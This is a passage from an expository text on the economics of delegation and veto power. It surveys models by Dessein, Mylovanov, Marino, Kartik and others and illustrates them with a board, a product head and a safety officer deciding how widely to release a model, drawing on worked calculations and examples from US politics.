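Mylovanov restates Dessein's result as a threshold. For a default *p*₀, unrestricted delegation is better than the veto when

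*b* ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/3.

When the expert's bias is above the threshold, the veto is better than unrestricted delegation as long as the principal is not too risk-averse, meaning that she does not mind a few large misses much more than many small ones. With a default of 0, the threshold is 1/3, but unrestricted delegation is already worse than having no expert once the bias exceeds about 0.29. So whenever the board would rather give the product head full control than do without him, it also does better to give him full control than to keep the right to cancel a release.

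A higher default lowers the threshold, from 0.2 when the default is 0.4 to 0.1 when it is 0.7. This makes sense because the gaps in the menu lie just above the default. When the default is low, the gaps remove moderate decisions, which hurts both sides, but when it is high enough, they remove the widest releases, which benefits the board.

Hu and Lei report that Lubensky and Schmidbauer later worked out the most informative equilibrium of the veto game and, like Dessein, found unrestricted delegation superior. This suggests that Dessein's comparison doesn't depend on a particularly bad equilibrium.

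### When a veto makes the expert hold back

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, the veto is better than unrestricted delegation for every difference in preferences the model allows. This result requires that the veto make the expert drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and that such projects be common enough.

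Suppose we change the product head's case so that a quarter of models are too dangerous to release at all, which makes θ exactly 0 for them, and θ is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for the rest. With full authority, the product head gives the dangerous models a small release of 0.1. He misses the board's ideal by 0.1 for these models, as he does for all the others, so the board's loss is still 0.0100.

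With a veto and a default of 0, the board refuses a request for 0.1, because most of the models for which the product head would make it are dangerous. Suppose the smallest release it accepts is now 0.2. A product head with a dangerous model gains nothing by asking for 0.2, since 0.2 and 0 are equally far from the 0.1 he wants. If he then holds the model back, the board loses nothing on the dangerous models. On the others, it loses 0.012, a little more than before, because the gaps in the menu are wider. Its average loss falls to 0.009, so the veto is now better than full authority. The two give the same average loss when one model in six is dangerous.

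The product head's aims are the same as before, but "no release" is now often exactly right, and he would never choose it if the decision were left to him. In Dessein's model, the right decision is almost never the default, so a veto would prevent few bad decisions and disrupt many reasonable ones.

Chiba and Leong (2023) give a starker example in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, in which a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser's reputation improves if the project succeeds, and he pays none of the cost, so he never recommends building nothing. Both sides know the project's cost. Suppose the project he picks is worth 0.8 to the city on average, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The city loses 0.2 on average if the adviser decides alone, but gains 0.16 on average if it can veto projects that cost more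 than 0.8. Chiba and Leong prove that unrestricted delegation is never the best arrangement when the adviser bears no cost.

Unlike the board, the city also knows the cost when it decides, so it can refuse the right projects without having to infer anything from the adviser's behaviour.

### A default that the principal does not want to use

In Dessein's comparison, the principal has to accept whatever default she is given. Mylovanov lets her choose it, and this changes the result.

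Suppose again that the product head has a bias of 0.1 and θ is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The board's best menu for him is the mirror image of the cautious officer's, and lets him choose any release up to 0.9, which is 1 − *b*. Mylovanov proposes setting the default at this cap, so that if the board refuses the product head's request, the company makes a release of 0.9.

Now suppose he asks for 0.5. The board infers that θ is 0.4, so the proposal is too wide by 0.1. The board accepts because the default is too wide by 0.5. It accepts every other proposal below the cap for the same reason. It knows each one is too wide, but its only alternative is the default, which is even wider.

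The product head has no reason to mislead the board, because he can get any release up to 0.9 by asking for it. He therefore asks for his favourite when θ is below 0.8, and for 0.9 otherwise.

We still need to check that the board would refuse a request above the cap. Suppose he asks for 1.0. He would prefer this to 0.9 only if his favourite is above 0.95, meaning θ is above 0.85. The average θ in those cases is 0.925, which is closer to 0.9 than to 1.0. The board therefore has good reason to refuse, which leaves him no reason to ask.

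The default determines which threats of refusal the product head has to take seriously. If the default were no release, the same threat would be empty, because a board choosing between 1.0 and 0 would accept the request whatever it had threatened.

The table shows what he can get with different defaults. The losses follow from the model and describe one equilibrium for each default.

| Default | Releases the product head can get | Board's loss |
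|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, and anything from 0.3 | 0.0107 |
| 0.4 | Anything up to 0.4, 0.6, and anything from 0.8 | 0.0113 |
| 0.9 | Anything up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| No veto | Anything | 0.0100 |

With a default of 0.9, the veto achieves the same loss as the best delegation. This is consistent with Dessein's result. At a default of 1 − *b*, his threshold is *b*/3, and the bias is always larger than that, so Mylovanov's default is always in the range where the veto can do better. The equal loss also fits Marino's result that even a fixed default can make the veto worthwhile if that default is the right decision often enough.

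The best default is exactly at the cap. If it were 0.8, the board would refuse a request for 0.85, because that request would imply a θ of 0.75, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.85. If it were 0.95, a product head who wanted 0.95 could get it by provoking a refusal. The best default becomes more extreme as the two sides' aims converge. A board whose product head had a bias of only 0.02 should set the default at 0.98, very close to an open release.

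If the board rejects a cautious proposal, the company makes a nearly open release, which most people would find odd in corporate governance. The arrangement works because the board never wants to veto a moderate proposal. An outsider would see no refusals and might conclude that the veto did nothing, but without it the product head would go above 0.9.

Real principals sometimes choose the default, which is what happens if they do not approve a proposal. Mylovanov cites the 2006 appropriations act for the US Department of Homeland Security, in which Congress made this choice programme by programme. The act gave the department $340 million for a system to track visitors and immigrants, but the department could not spend $160 million of this until the congressional appropriations committees had approved a plan. The act attached no such condition to $456 million for customs systems.

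### How general the result is

The general version of this result, which Mylovanov calls the *veto-power principle*, is that a principal with a veto and the right default can reproduce what she could have achieved by committing to a menu. He starts with an expert who only gives advice, sending messages to which the principal responds with decisions. The expert could instead propose those decisions directly, and the principal could accept them and refuse everything else. She would be willing to accept them because she was already willing to make the same decisions in response to the messages.

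A menu is harder to reproduce, because it may contain decisions that the principal would want to reverse once she sees the expert choose them. If the expert always leans in the same direction, the solution is to set the default at the menu's most extreme decision in that direction, which is the highest decision for an expert who wants too much.

The principal will then accept anything on the menu. If the expert's choice is higher than she would like, the default is at least as high, so she can't gain by refusing. If his choice is lower than she would like, which can happen when the menu has gaps, the expert preferred it to the default even though he wants more than she does, so she must prefer it too. Suppose the menu contains only 0.3 and 0.9, and θ is 0.45. The product head wants 0.55 and chooses 0.3, which is closer than 0.9. The board wants 0.45, so it prefers 0.3 to 0.9 by an even wider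 margin.

The expert need not be biased in the same direction in every state. Mylovanov calls preferences *regular* unless the expert wants more than the principal in some low state and less than she does in some higher one. Preferences are still regular if the expert wants too little when little is needed and too much when a lot is needed, but not if the expert always prefers a more moderate decision than the principal does.

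Mylovanov claims in his working paper that regularity is necessary and sufficient for the principle to hold for every menu. His example of a failure without regularity is an expert whose favourite is θ/2 + 1/4. This expert wants 0.35 when θ is 0.2 and 0.65 when θ is 0.8. The menu runs from 1/3 to 2/3. If the default is 2/3, the principal will refuse a proposal of 0.65, because she infers from it that θ is 0.8, which is slightly closer to the default. If the default is 1/3, she will refuse a proposal of 0.35, because she infers that θ is 0.2, which is again slightly closer to the default.

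Mylovanov concludes that no default can reproduce this menu, but a default of 1/2 seems to do so. When θ is 0.8, the proposal of 0.65 is 0.15 away from θ and the default is 0.30 away. For every proposal strictly inside the menu, the default is twice as far from θ as the proposal. The principal also prefers the proposals at the two ends to the default, so she accepts everything on the menu. If she takes any proposal outside the menu as a sign that θ is 1/2, she refuses it, and the expert gains nothing by making it. Mylovanov notes that a default of 1/2 reproduces unrestricted delegation to this expert.

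His separate proof that regularity is necessary uses the same kind of menu for any preferences that are not regular. He rules out defaults between the menu's two ends without working through them, and the default of 1/2 casts doubt on this step. His argument that regularity is sufficient is unaffected, and it covers the product head and anyone else with a constant bias.

The claim also became narrower between versions. In the working paper's abstract, a veto can produce any outcome that a menu could. In Mylovanov's published article (2008), the principal can use a veto to achieve an optimal outcome. The narrower claim is enough for a principal designing a procedure, because she would only want to match the results of an optimal menu.

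### Why the principal must give up almost everything else

The board may not do better with more than one alternative to fall back on. Suppose it could replace the product head's proposal with either 0.9 or 0.5. When he asks for 0.65, the board infers that θ is 0.55. It prefers 0.5, which misses by only 0.05, while the proposal misses by 0.1. It would replace every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7 for the same reason. The product head would anticipate this and stop asking for what he wanted, so the board would lose the information that made his proposals useful.

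Mylovanov proves that this is a general problem in the model with a constant bias and evenly spread θ. Unless the expert may choose decisions up to the top of the scale, the principal's set of possible replacements must include the highest decision he is meant to be able to choose and no others from his range. She would correct his bias after the fact too often if the set included any other decision from that range, and she couldn't enforce the cap if it included none of them.

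The House in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model is in much the same position when it gives up the right to amend. Each amendment would look like an improvement at the time, but a committee that expects amendments writes less informative bills. The House can solve this problem by voting for a closed rule before it sees the bill. A board that keeps the right to reconsider still has the problem, even if it intends never to use that right.

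A veto is more practical than a menu that would do equally well in the model, because the principal has to specify only the default decision, whereas a menu has to cover every decision the expert might reasonably want. Mylovanov quotes a similar point from Justice Byron White's dissent in the 1983 US Supreme Court case that struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress block decisions it had delegated to the executive. White argued that without this veto, Congress would have to either write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking over to the executive and the agencies.

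A veto can also protect a principal who would be liable for unauthorised decisions. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after one of its members issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to drive away the company's customers. The society had never authorised the opinion, but it appeared to outsiders to come from the society. Afterwards, the society required someone not involved in drafting an opinion to approve it. A list of permitted opinions would not have given the same protection, because outsiders could not have known what was on it.

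### Other equilibria

A default of 0.9 makes the good equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the board refuses every proposal for a narrower release because it believes any such proposal means θ is 0.9. The product head then has no reason to propose one. The company makes a release of 0.9 every time, and the board's average loss is about 0.243, nearly three times what it would be if the board had no expert and chose a release of 0.5.

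The board's theory is strange. If the product head asks for 0.5 when he could have 0.9, his favourite must be below 0.7, so θ must be below 0.6 and the board should accept. But the example shows how much the board can lose with an extreme default if it doesn't understand what the proposals mean. With a default near 0.5, it would lose far less from such a breakdown.

Mylovanov acknowledges that a veto typically has several equilibria, whereas a menu often has only one. He suggests that principals and experts may be able to agree on which equilibrium to play, and mentions that Congress and NASA have written down how they expect the agency to carry out its appropriations law. Such an understanding has no legal force in the model, but once both sides expect the good equilibrium, neither gains by departing from it.

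### An expert who wants the same thing whatever the facts

The veto-power principle applies only to menus of definite decisions, because a principal who has not committed herself will usually want to choose a decision directly rather than draw one by lottery. But for some experts, a menu without lotteries is useless.

If a policy-maker randomly vetoes half of the aggressive proposals from a political adviser who wants the aggressive policy whatever the facts, she becomes indifferent between proposing that policy and proposing the mild one. Hu and Lei calculate what he gains if she then reports honestly. The two policies are equally likely to suit the facts. A suitable policy is worth 1 to him, an unsuitable one −3, and the status quo 0. If he acts on his own, he keeps the status quo. With the random veto, he gets 1 when the mild policy suits the facts and 0.5 on average when the aggressive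 one does, so his expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.75.

The policy-maker could make the expert indifferent in other ways, for example by choosing at random between several new policies. Hu and Lei prove that he should randomise only between one new policy and the status quo, provided that he is more risk-averse than the expert about the new policies. For any lottery between two new policies, some intermediate policy is worth just as much to the expert, and the policy-maker prefers it to the lottery because he dislikes risk more than she does. He can therefore replace any lottery between new policies with a single policy and rely on the veto alone to keep the expert honest.

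This conclusion can fail if the principal is less risk-averse than the expert. In one of Hu and Lei's examples, the principal can get almost exactly what he wants without using the veto, by choosing lotteries that he barely minds and the expert dislikes.

Hu and Lei also work out the best random veto when decisions lie on a scale. The expert always wants a higher decision. The principal wants the decision to match the state, θ, and his loss is the square of the gap between them. The status quo gives him the same payoff in every state. Suppose that θ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, that the status quo is as bad for him as a gap of 0.5, and that the expert values it as much as a decision of 0. By their formula, the principal should always accept proposals up to about 0.42. The expert proposes 0.42 whenever θ is below about 0.65. When θ is higher, she proposes more, and he vetoes with a probability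 that rises with the proposal. When θ is 1, she proposes about 0.87, and he vetoes it about half the time.

Even in the highest states, then, the principal should ask for a lower decision than he wants. When the decision is already close to θ, lowering it slightly adds very little to his loss, and it lets him veto less often, which reduces his loss by more. His average loss is about 0.065, compared with 0.083 if he ignored the expert. Random vetoes therefore get some value from an otherwise useless expert, but they remove only about a fifth of the loss, because the principal has to keep vetoing proposals he knows are good.

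The status quo can be bad for the principal and still serve this purpose. In the same setting, Hu and Lei find that a random veto is worth using as long as his loss from the status quo is less than 0.75, which is nine times his loss from ignoring the expert. But if he expects θ to be high enough, he does better to fix a decision in advance and give the expert no choice. In that case, their interests are already close, and he would lose more from the vetoes than he would gain from her information.

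### When the expert holds the veto instead

Whether the expert proposes or blocks, the outcome depends heavily on the default. When the product head proposes, moving the default from 0 to 0.9 turns the board's veto from a liability into the best arrangement available. When the safety officer can block, a narrow release is also a much better default than no release.

However, the default serves a different purpose in each case. Under ratification, it is a threat. The board sets the default at a decision the board would rarely want, which gives it a reason to accept the product head's proposals. Under a right to block, the default often takes effect. With the best pair of options, an officer with a bias of 0.1 blocks in 60% of cases. The default therefore has to be a sensible decision, such as the narrow release that a board would choose if it knew only that the officer had objected to a wider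 one.

The veto-power principle doesn't apply to the officer either. Its proof assumes that the expert can name any decision on the menu, so that a single default can support a whole range of outcomes. The officer can choose between only two outcomes, wherever the board sets the default.

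## How does a proposer adapt when an expert may block?

Management can anticipate a block and shape its proposal accordingly. If it knows exactly what the officer would accept, it offers just enough to avoid a block. If it doesn't know, it may do best to offer her a range of options, and in one standard case it does best to let her have whatever she wants. She blocks nothing in that case either, but she does far better than when management knows what she would accept.

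### When the proposer knows what the expert will accept

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied budgets that an official proposes and local voters can only approve or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences. If the voters reject the proposal, spending falls back to a level set in advance by law. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority likes at least as well as the fallback.

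The same reasoning applies to the safety officer. As before, 0 is no release and 1 is an open release, but management now wants an open release whatever the tests show. Let *v* be the release that the officer wants. If *v* is 0.3 and the default is no release, management proposes 0.6, which is as far above 0.3 as no release is below it. She has no reason to refuse, but accepting leaves her no better off. If *v* is 0.5 or more, management gets an open release.

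A less drastic default can help the officer. If the default *s* is below her preferred level *v*, management can go up to 2*v* − *s*. An officer who wants 0.4 therefore gets 0.8 when the default is no release, but 0.6 when it is a narrow release of 0.2. But an officer who wants only 0.05 would rather keep the default at 0, because she then gets 0.1 instead of 0.2. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in budgets, and concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, because otherwise he can threaten them with no service at all.

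Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory on school districts in Oregon. A district there could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on what it had spent in 1916. Districts with a low base had to ask voters to approve their budget every year, and the fallback if voters refused was often zero. If the theory is right, these districts should spend more than otherwise similar ones. Romer and Rosenthal also warned about a proposal in Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency whose programme Congress could not bear to lose might end up with a larger budget.

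The officer's position also changes if a higher authority can *override* her, going ahead despite her block. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews models of the US president's veto, which Congress can override with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. The proposer then needs to satisfy only the president or the legislator whose vote decides an override, whichever is more accommodating. Suppose the officer wants 0.3 and a board that can override her wants 0.45. Management proposes 0.9, which the board is just willing to support, and the officer's right to block has no effect. If the board wants only 0.2, management has to satisfy the officer and proposes 0.6.

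### Threats and bluffs

Management usually has to guess what the officer would accept, so letting her speak first may help. In *Veto Threats*, Matthews (1989) studied a game in which the veto holder makes a nonbinding statement, the proposer makes one proposal, and the veto holder then accepts or refuses it.

The officer can't just announce her favourite. If she said 0.3 and management believed her, it would offer 0.6, which is no better for her than a block. She would do better to say 0.15 and get exactly 0.3. Management would anticipate this and stop believing precise statements.

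Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose management considers all values of *v* between 0 and 1 equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from its favourite. (Unless credited to a source, these numbers and the others below for the officer and management are original calculations from the published models.) The officer says whether she can accept an open release. If she says yes, management proposes 1. If she says no, it proposes a compromise of 2 − √2, or about 0.59. She says yes when *v* is above 0.79, because an open release is then closer to her favourite than the compromise is.

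Many of her threats are bluffs. When *v* is between 0.5 and 0.79, she says she can't accept an open release, although she would accept one if management offered nothing else. When *v* is below 0.29, she blocks even the compromise. In *Veto Threats*, Matthews notes the irony that only the compromise proposal is ever vetoed. Management proposes an open release only after she has said she will agree to it.

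There is also always an equilibrium in which management ignores what she says. It then makes its best single proposal, 2/3, and she blocks it whenever *v* is below 1/3.

### Offering a menu instead of a guess

Management doesn't have to guess if it can offer several options at once, such as a staged release alongside an open one. Kartik and colleagues ask which options a proposer should offer when the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and only the blocking party knows her ideal, *v*.

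When all values of *v* are equally likely and losses are squared, management's best menu contains everything from 0 to 1. The officer then always gets exactly what she wants, even though management controls the agenda and always wants an open release.

| Procedure | Cases she blocks | Management's average loss | Officer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management proposes only an open release | 50% | 0.500 | 0.083 |
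| Management makes its best single proposal, 2/3 | 33% | 0.407 | 0.037 |
| She talks first, then management makes one proposal | 29% | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| Management offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.333 | 0 |
| Management knows *v* | 0% | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Management's expected loss from the single proposal is exactly 11/27. The expert blocks the proposal a third of the time, and management loses 1. The rest of the time, the outcome misses management's ideal by 1/3, and management loses 1/9. With the full menu, management loses (1 − *v*)², which averages 1/3.

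The last two rows show how much the officer benefits from being the only one who knows her preferences. If management learned *v*, its loss would halve, and the officer would do as badly on average as if management always proposed an open release. A reviewer who announces exactly when she would block may therefore encourage proposals that she would only just accept.

To see why management offers so much, suppose it removes every option strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If all values of *v* are equally likely, this hurts management because the release varies more while its average stays the same, which is also why a gap in the menu hurts the board. If low values of *v* are more likely than high ones, the officer moves down to 0.4 more often than up to 0.6, so removing the options hurts management even more. Management can gain by forcing her to choose only if high values are more likely.

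Kartik and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let *f*(*v*) be the density of *v*, which measures how likely each value is, and let *F*(*v*) be the probability that her ideal is at or below *v*. Let *u*′(*v*) be what the proposer still gains from a slightly higher decision at *v*, and let κ measure how quickly this gain shrinks, at its slowest, as decisions approach the proposer's ideal. The full menu is best if

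κ*F*(*v*) − *u*′(*v*)*f*(*v*)

never falls as *v* goes from 0 to 1. It is enough that *f* never rises, or that the proposer is sufficiently risk-averse. The result holds even if the proposer can put lotteries on the menu.

At the other extreme, management should offer only an open release if its loss is proportional to the distance and high values of *v* are more likely. Suppose the density is 2*v*. If management proposes only 1, the officer accepts three quarters of the time, so the average release is 0.75. If management lets her choose freely, the average is 0.67. With the opposite density, 2(1 − *v*), the averages are 0.25 and 0.33, so letting her choose freely is better.

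Between these extremes, management offers everything from some minimum *c* up to 1. This is the best menu for many common distributions, including the normal, if the proposer's loss is linear, squared or a mixture of the two.

| Density of *v* | Best menu if management's loss is proportional to the distance | Best menu if its loss is the square of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − *v*), so she probably wants little | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
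| 1, so all values are equally likely | Any minimum does equally well | 0 to 1 |
| 2*v*, so she probably wants a lot | Only 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3*v*², so this is more likely still | Only 1 | 0.73 to 1 |

A proposer whose loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal always has a reason to offer something slightly short of that ideal. If its ideal is 1, proposing 0.99 barely increases its loss, while the chance of avoiding a block rises by a good deal more. Proposing the ideal itself makes sense only if the proposer minds even a very small concession.

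A prosecutor who charges a defendant only with murder gives the jury a choice between a murder conviction and acquittal. Under the American doctrine of lesser-included offences, the jury can also convict on a less serious offence that the main charge contains, so the doctrine turns one charge into something like the full menu. This may help a prosecutor who could otherwise bring only one charge, even though the doctrine seems to favour defendants, because a jury that thinks murder goes too far can still convict on a lesser offence.

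### Why closer agreement earns less choice

The last table illustrates two general results that Kartik and colleagues prove for menus with a minimum. Within each row, a more risk-averse proposer offers at least as much choice, because it is more worried about a block. Down the right-hand column, the officer gets less choice as she becomes more likely to want a wide release.

The second result reverses the usual rule in delegation theory, that a board gives an officer more freedom when her aims are closer to its own. That rule applies when the board delegates to benefit from her knowledge, and it is why the floor on the best menu rises with her bias. In the veto model, management offers her choices only to avoid a block, so it has less need to offer them when she is likely to accept what it wants anyway.

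A salesperson on commission faces a similar problem if customers can buy only the products he shows them. Wealthier customers are more likely to want the expensive products, so he shows them fewer cheap ones. He shows the whole range to a customer who might leave without buying anything.

The two rules lead to opposite predictions about how much freedom a legislature will give a president it disagrees with. Kartik and colleagues point to the 2007 bill that funded the US war in Iraq. Congress first passed a version that set April 2008 as the deadline for withdrawing troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the Democrats who controlled Congress lacked the votes to override him. The version that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left more to the president's judgement. Congress is unlikely to have done this because it had come to trust him more. In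 most cases, though, trust and the threat of a veto probably both play a part, and it is difficult to tell how much of a president's discretion comes from each.

### When the officer knows something about the model

In this theory, if management learned *v*, it would know what the officer will accept but would have no reason to change its own view of the right release. This assumption fits a customer's taste better than a safety review, where the officer objects because of something in the test results.

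The theory can still describe management correctly if management wants an open release whatever the results. In the standard model with an officer whose bias is 0.1, management chooses about 0.63 if it can make only one proposal. The officer blocks that in 42% of cases, and the board's average loss is 0.044, almost the same as if management shared the board's aims. If management can offer a menu, it again offers everything from 0 to 1, and the board's loss drops to 0.0093, only slightly more than under the best delegation.

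So the board may gain much more from letting management propose several options than from appointing a management with better motives. The board benefits because the officer chooses among the options based on the evidence, even though management doesn't care about the evidence. However, if management expects most models to pass the officer's tests easily, it has less reason to offer narrow releases, and the board loses this benefit in cases where the officer would have wanted one.

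The analysis changes again if management cares what the tests found, because whatever the officer says or chooses then affects what management wants to propose. Kartik and colleagues cite Forges and Renault's *Strategic Information Transmission with Sender's Approval* (2021) as another study of a single round of talk before a veto. When the talk is about facts that matter to both sides, there may be no equilibrium in which they always reach agreement.

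An artificial example shows how this can happen. It has three possible release plans and three equally likely test results. Management prefers any release to none, but its favourite plan depends on the test result, which only the officer knows.

| Test result | Officer's first choice | Her second choice | Plan she would block | Management's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plan 3 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
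| B | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 2 |
| C | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 1 | Plan 3 |

For every result, there are two plans that both sides prefer to no release. But suppose the officer can get any of the three plans by saying the right thing. She will ask for plan 3 only after result A, so when she does, management infers that the result was A and responds with plan 1.

Restricting the choice to two plans doesn't help. If she can get only plan 1 or plan 2, she asks for plan 1 after A or B and for plan 2 after C. A request for plan 2 then reveals C, so management responds with plan 3. The other two pairs fail in the same way. If management ignores her and always proposes the same plan, she blocks it after one of the three results. She therefore sometimes blocks in every equilibrium, even though there is always a plan that both sides prefer to no release.

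The expert's incentive to lie can cause trouble only when there are at least three possible results, provided that management would always rather propose a plan she is sure to accept than risk a block. With two results, either some plan is acceptable to her after both, and management can always propose it, or no such plan exists. If none exists, she has no reason to lie, because lying would get her a plan she would block.

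A binding menu would solve the problem in the table. If management committed to accepting any of the three plans and let the expert pick, she would take her first choice every time. Management would get only its second-best acceptable plan, but it would never face a block.

### Proposing again after a block

If the officer blocks a release, the company can come back next month with a narrower one. But Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that a proposer who knows the officer's preferences makes the same offer however many chances it has. The officer gains nothing by refusing, because she expects the same offer again.

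Private preferences make refusal more useful to her. Take an example from Cameron and McCarty in which the officer wants either 0.25 or 0.6, and both sides' losses are simply the distance from their favourite. Management would like to start with an open release and, if she blocks it, offer 0.5, which even the strict officer would accept. But the lenient officer prefers 0.5 to 1, so she is tempted to block the first proposal and wait. If a block ends the matter for good with probability ρ, waiting gives her an expected loss of

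0.1(1 − ρ) + 0.6ρ,

while accepting an open release gives her a loss of 0.4. She accepts only if ρ is at least 0.6. When it is lower, she may block a proposal that she prefers to no release, in order to look stricter than she is. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that a proposer who can always return with another offer need not be in a weak bargaining position, even though the expert can keep refusing until the offers improve. Under some conditions, there are equilibria in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit to a menu. It does so by "leapfrogging", or reaching agreement first with the types of expert from whom it gains least.

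With the same two officers, for example, management can start by proposing a release just below 0.2. The strict officer, who wants 0.25, accepts. The lenient one, who wants 0.6, expects management to propose an open release next. That is 0.4 from her favourite, and the first offer is slightly further away, so she blocks it as long as the wait is short. Management then knows she is the lenient officer and can insist on an open release. If the two officers are equally likely, the average release is just under 0.6, compared with 0.5 if management makes an offer of 0.5 that both would accept.

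Leapfrogging wouldn't work in ordinary haggling over a price, because every buyer wants a lower price and a seller who starts with a very low one will sell to everybody. The lenient officer, by contrast, refuses a very narrow release because she wants a wider one, so it would be wrong to count her block as caution.

The full menu avoids these complications. Kartik and colleagues argue that when it is the proposer's best menu, being able to propose again later makes no difference, because the bargaining effectively ends at the first opportunity.

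A proposer can also refuse to compromise because they like risk. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) uses repeated proposals to explain brinkmanship, and one of the two kinds of equilibrium in its basic model involves a risk-seeking proposer. This fits the finding that a more risk-averse proposer offers more choice.

Reputation also matters across projects. If the officer will review many models, blocking an early one may persuade management that she is strict and bring better proposals later. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which Congress expects a new president to use vetoes in this way. Congress makes its early bills more accommodating to give him less reason to build a reputation, then concedes less towards the end of his time in office. This pattern should appear only when the two sides are far apart. Consistent with this, measures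 of presidential support fell over time when the president's opponents controlled Congress but not when his own party did.

### Few blocks do not show a weak veto

If an officer has never blocked a release, her record doesn't show which of three situations she was in. She may have accepted whatever management wanted, or she may have worked under one of the procedures in the last two rows of the table of procedures. In one of these, management knows exactly how far it can push her, and she often ends up no better off than with no release. In the other, management lets her choose the release herself.

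Cameron and McCarty draw the same conclusion about presidents. If Congress knows what the president will accept, it never sends him a bill he would veto, yet his power to veto still moves policy towards what he wants. In their models with private preferences, vetoes are more likely when the two sides are further apart, so a change in the number of vetoes may reflect a change in disagreement rather than in power.

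Evidence on presidential threats supports the idea that a veto can work without being used. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes a sharp fall in vetoes over three decades in which presidents routinely threatened them. *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell 2016) examines hundreds of riders, which are provisions that Congress attaches to spending bills to force unwanted policies on the president. It compares riders that drew a veto threat between 1985 and 2008 with riders that did not, and finds that threats brought the final legislation closer to the president's preferences. However, presidents choose which riders to threaten, so some of the difference could arise because they threatened those they expected to defeat.

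*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, by Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, tests Matthews's model more directly, using 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1946 to 1992. In the model, Congress makes larger concessions after a veto threat. According to Cameron and McCarty, the evidence strongly supports the model.

Frequent blocks are no better as a measure of influence. Congress sometimes passes a bill hoping that the president will veto it and look extreme to voters. Cameron and McCarty cite a study of newspaper coverage which found that reporters had predicted most vetoes. That is hard to explain if vetoes happen only because Congress misjudges what the president will accept. Management could similarly propose a release that it knows the officer will block, to make her look unreasonable to the board.

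A better measure is how often projects go ahead over the reviewer's objections. Some historians think early US presidents felt free to veto bills only to protect the Constitution. If so, Cameron and McCarty point out, laws that the president opposed should have been more common before this custom broke down than after. A company could make a similar comparison if, before giving its safety officer the right to block releases, it had recorded her opinion of each one. It would also need to keep management's early drafts, because otherwise a plan that management narrowed to avoid a block would look like one she had never objected to.

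## Would advice alone do as well as a veto?

Often it would. If the decision is yes or no and the principal knows nothing that the expert doesn't, she loses nothing by merely listening. If the question is when to launch, and the expert would rather launch late, advice can do as well as the best delegation. The main argument for a formal right to block is that the person who hears the advice may not be the principal. A management that is keen to launch will ignore warnings that the board would have followed. (Figures for the officer, the board and management that have no source are again original calculations.)

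### Advice on a yes-or-no decision

In the launch example, the cautious officer's right to block raised the board's average payoff from 0.20 to 0.30. Suppose instead that she can only advise the board to "launch" or "hold". She says "hold" when the probability of an accident, *q*, is above her limit of 0.04. The board infers that *q* is between 0.04 and 0.08, and 0.06 on average. This is above the board's limit of 0.05, so the board holds. When she says "launch", *q* is 0.02 on average, so the board launches. The outcome is the same as under a right to block for every value of *q*, so the board's average payoff is again 0.30.

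If the board knew that *q* was 0.045, it would overrule her. But she has no reason to reveal this, because she wants the launch held back whenever *q* is above 0.04 and will say whatever achieves that.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. As before, let *U* be what a launch is worth to the board, and suppose the board would launch if it had no officer. A right to block changes the outcome only when she objects, so the board gains from it exactly when

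E[*U* | she objects] < 0.

A board that only hears the expert's advice calculates the same average, E[*U* | she says "hold"], and follows that advice exactly when the average is negative. If the board would not launch without her, giving her a veto lets it propose every launch, and the outcome changes only when she consents. The board gains exactly when E[*U* | she consents] is positive, which is also when it would follow her advice to launch. So for an uninformed principal, giving the expert a veto is worthwhile in exactly the cases where the principal would follow her advice.

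In the other cases, advice is better than a veto. An officer with a limit of 0.01 objects to so many launches that their average *q* is only 0.045, so the board ignores her objections and gets 0.20. If she could block launches, the board would get 0.1125.

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice and full authority are equivalent when the expert sees a noisy signal of whether a project is good and values a good project more than the principal does. If the principal would have accepted the project without advice, she always follows the expert's advice. If she would have rejected it, she follows his advice as long as his bias is below some limit.

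That limit can be loose. Suppose a third of projects are good, and a good project is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one −1. The expert's signal is a score *s* between 0 and 1, with density 2*s* for good projects and 2(1 − *s*) for bad ones. If the principal saw the score, she would accept projects that scored above 2/3. An expert who values a good project at 4 and a bad one at −1 recommends any project that scores above 1/3. His recommendation raises the chance that the project is good from a third to a half, so she is just willing to follow it. If he values a good project at 2 instead, following his advice gives her three quarters of what she would gain by seeing the scores herself.

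Advice works only if both sides expect it to. There is always another equilibrium in which the principal ignores the expert, who then has no reason to say anything useful. Garfagnini and colleagues set this equilibrium aside as unnatural. But a board that habitually ignores its safety officer may be in it, and giving the officer a veto would get the board out.

### Advice on how far to go

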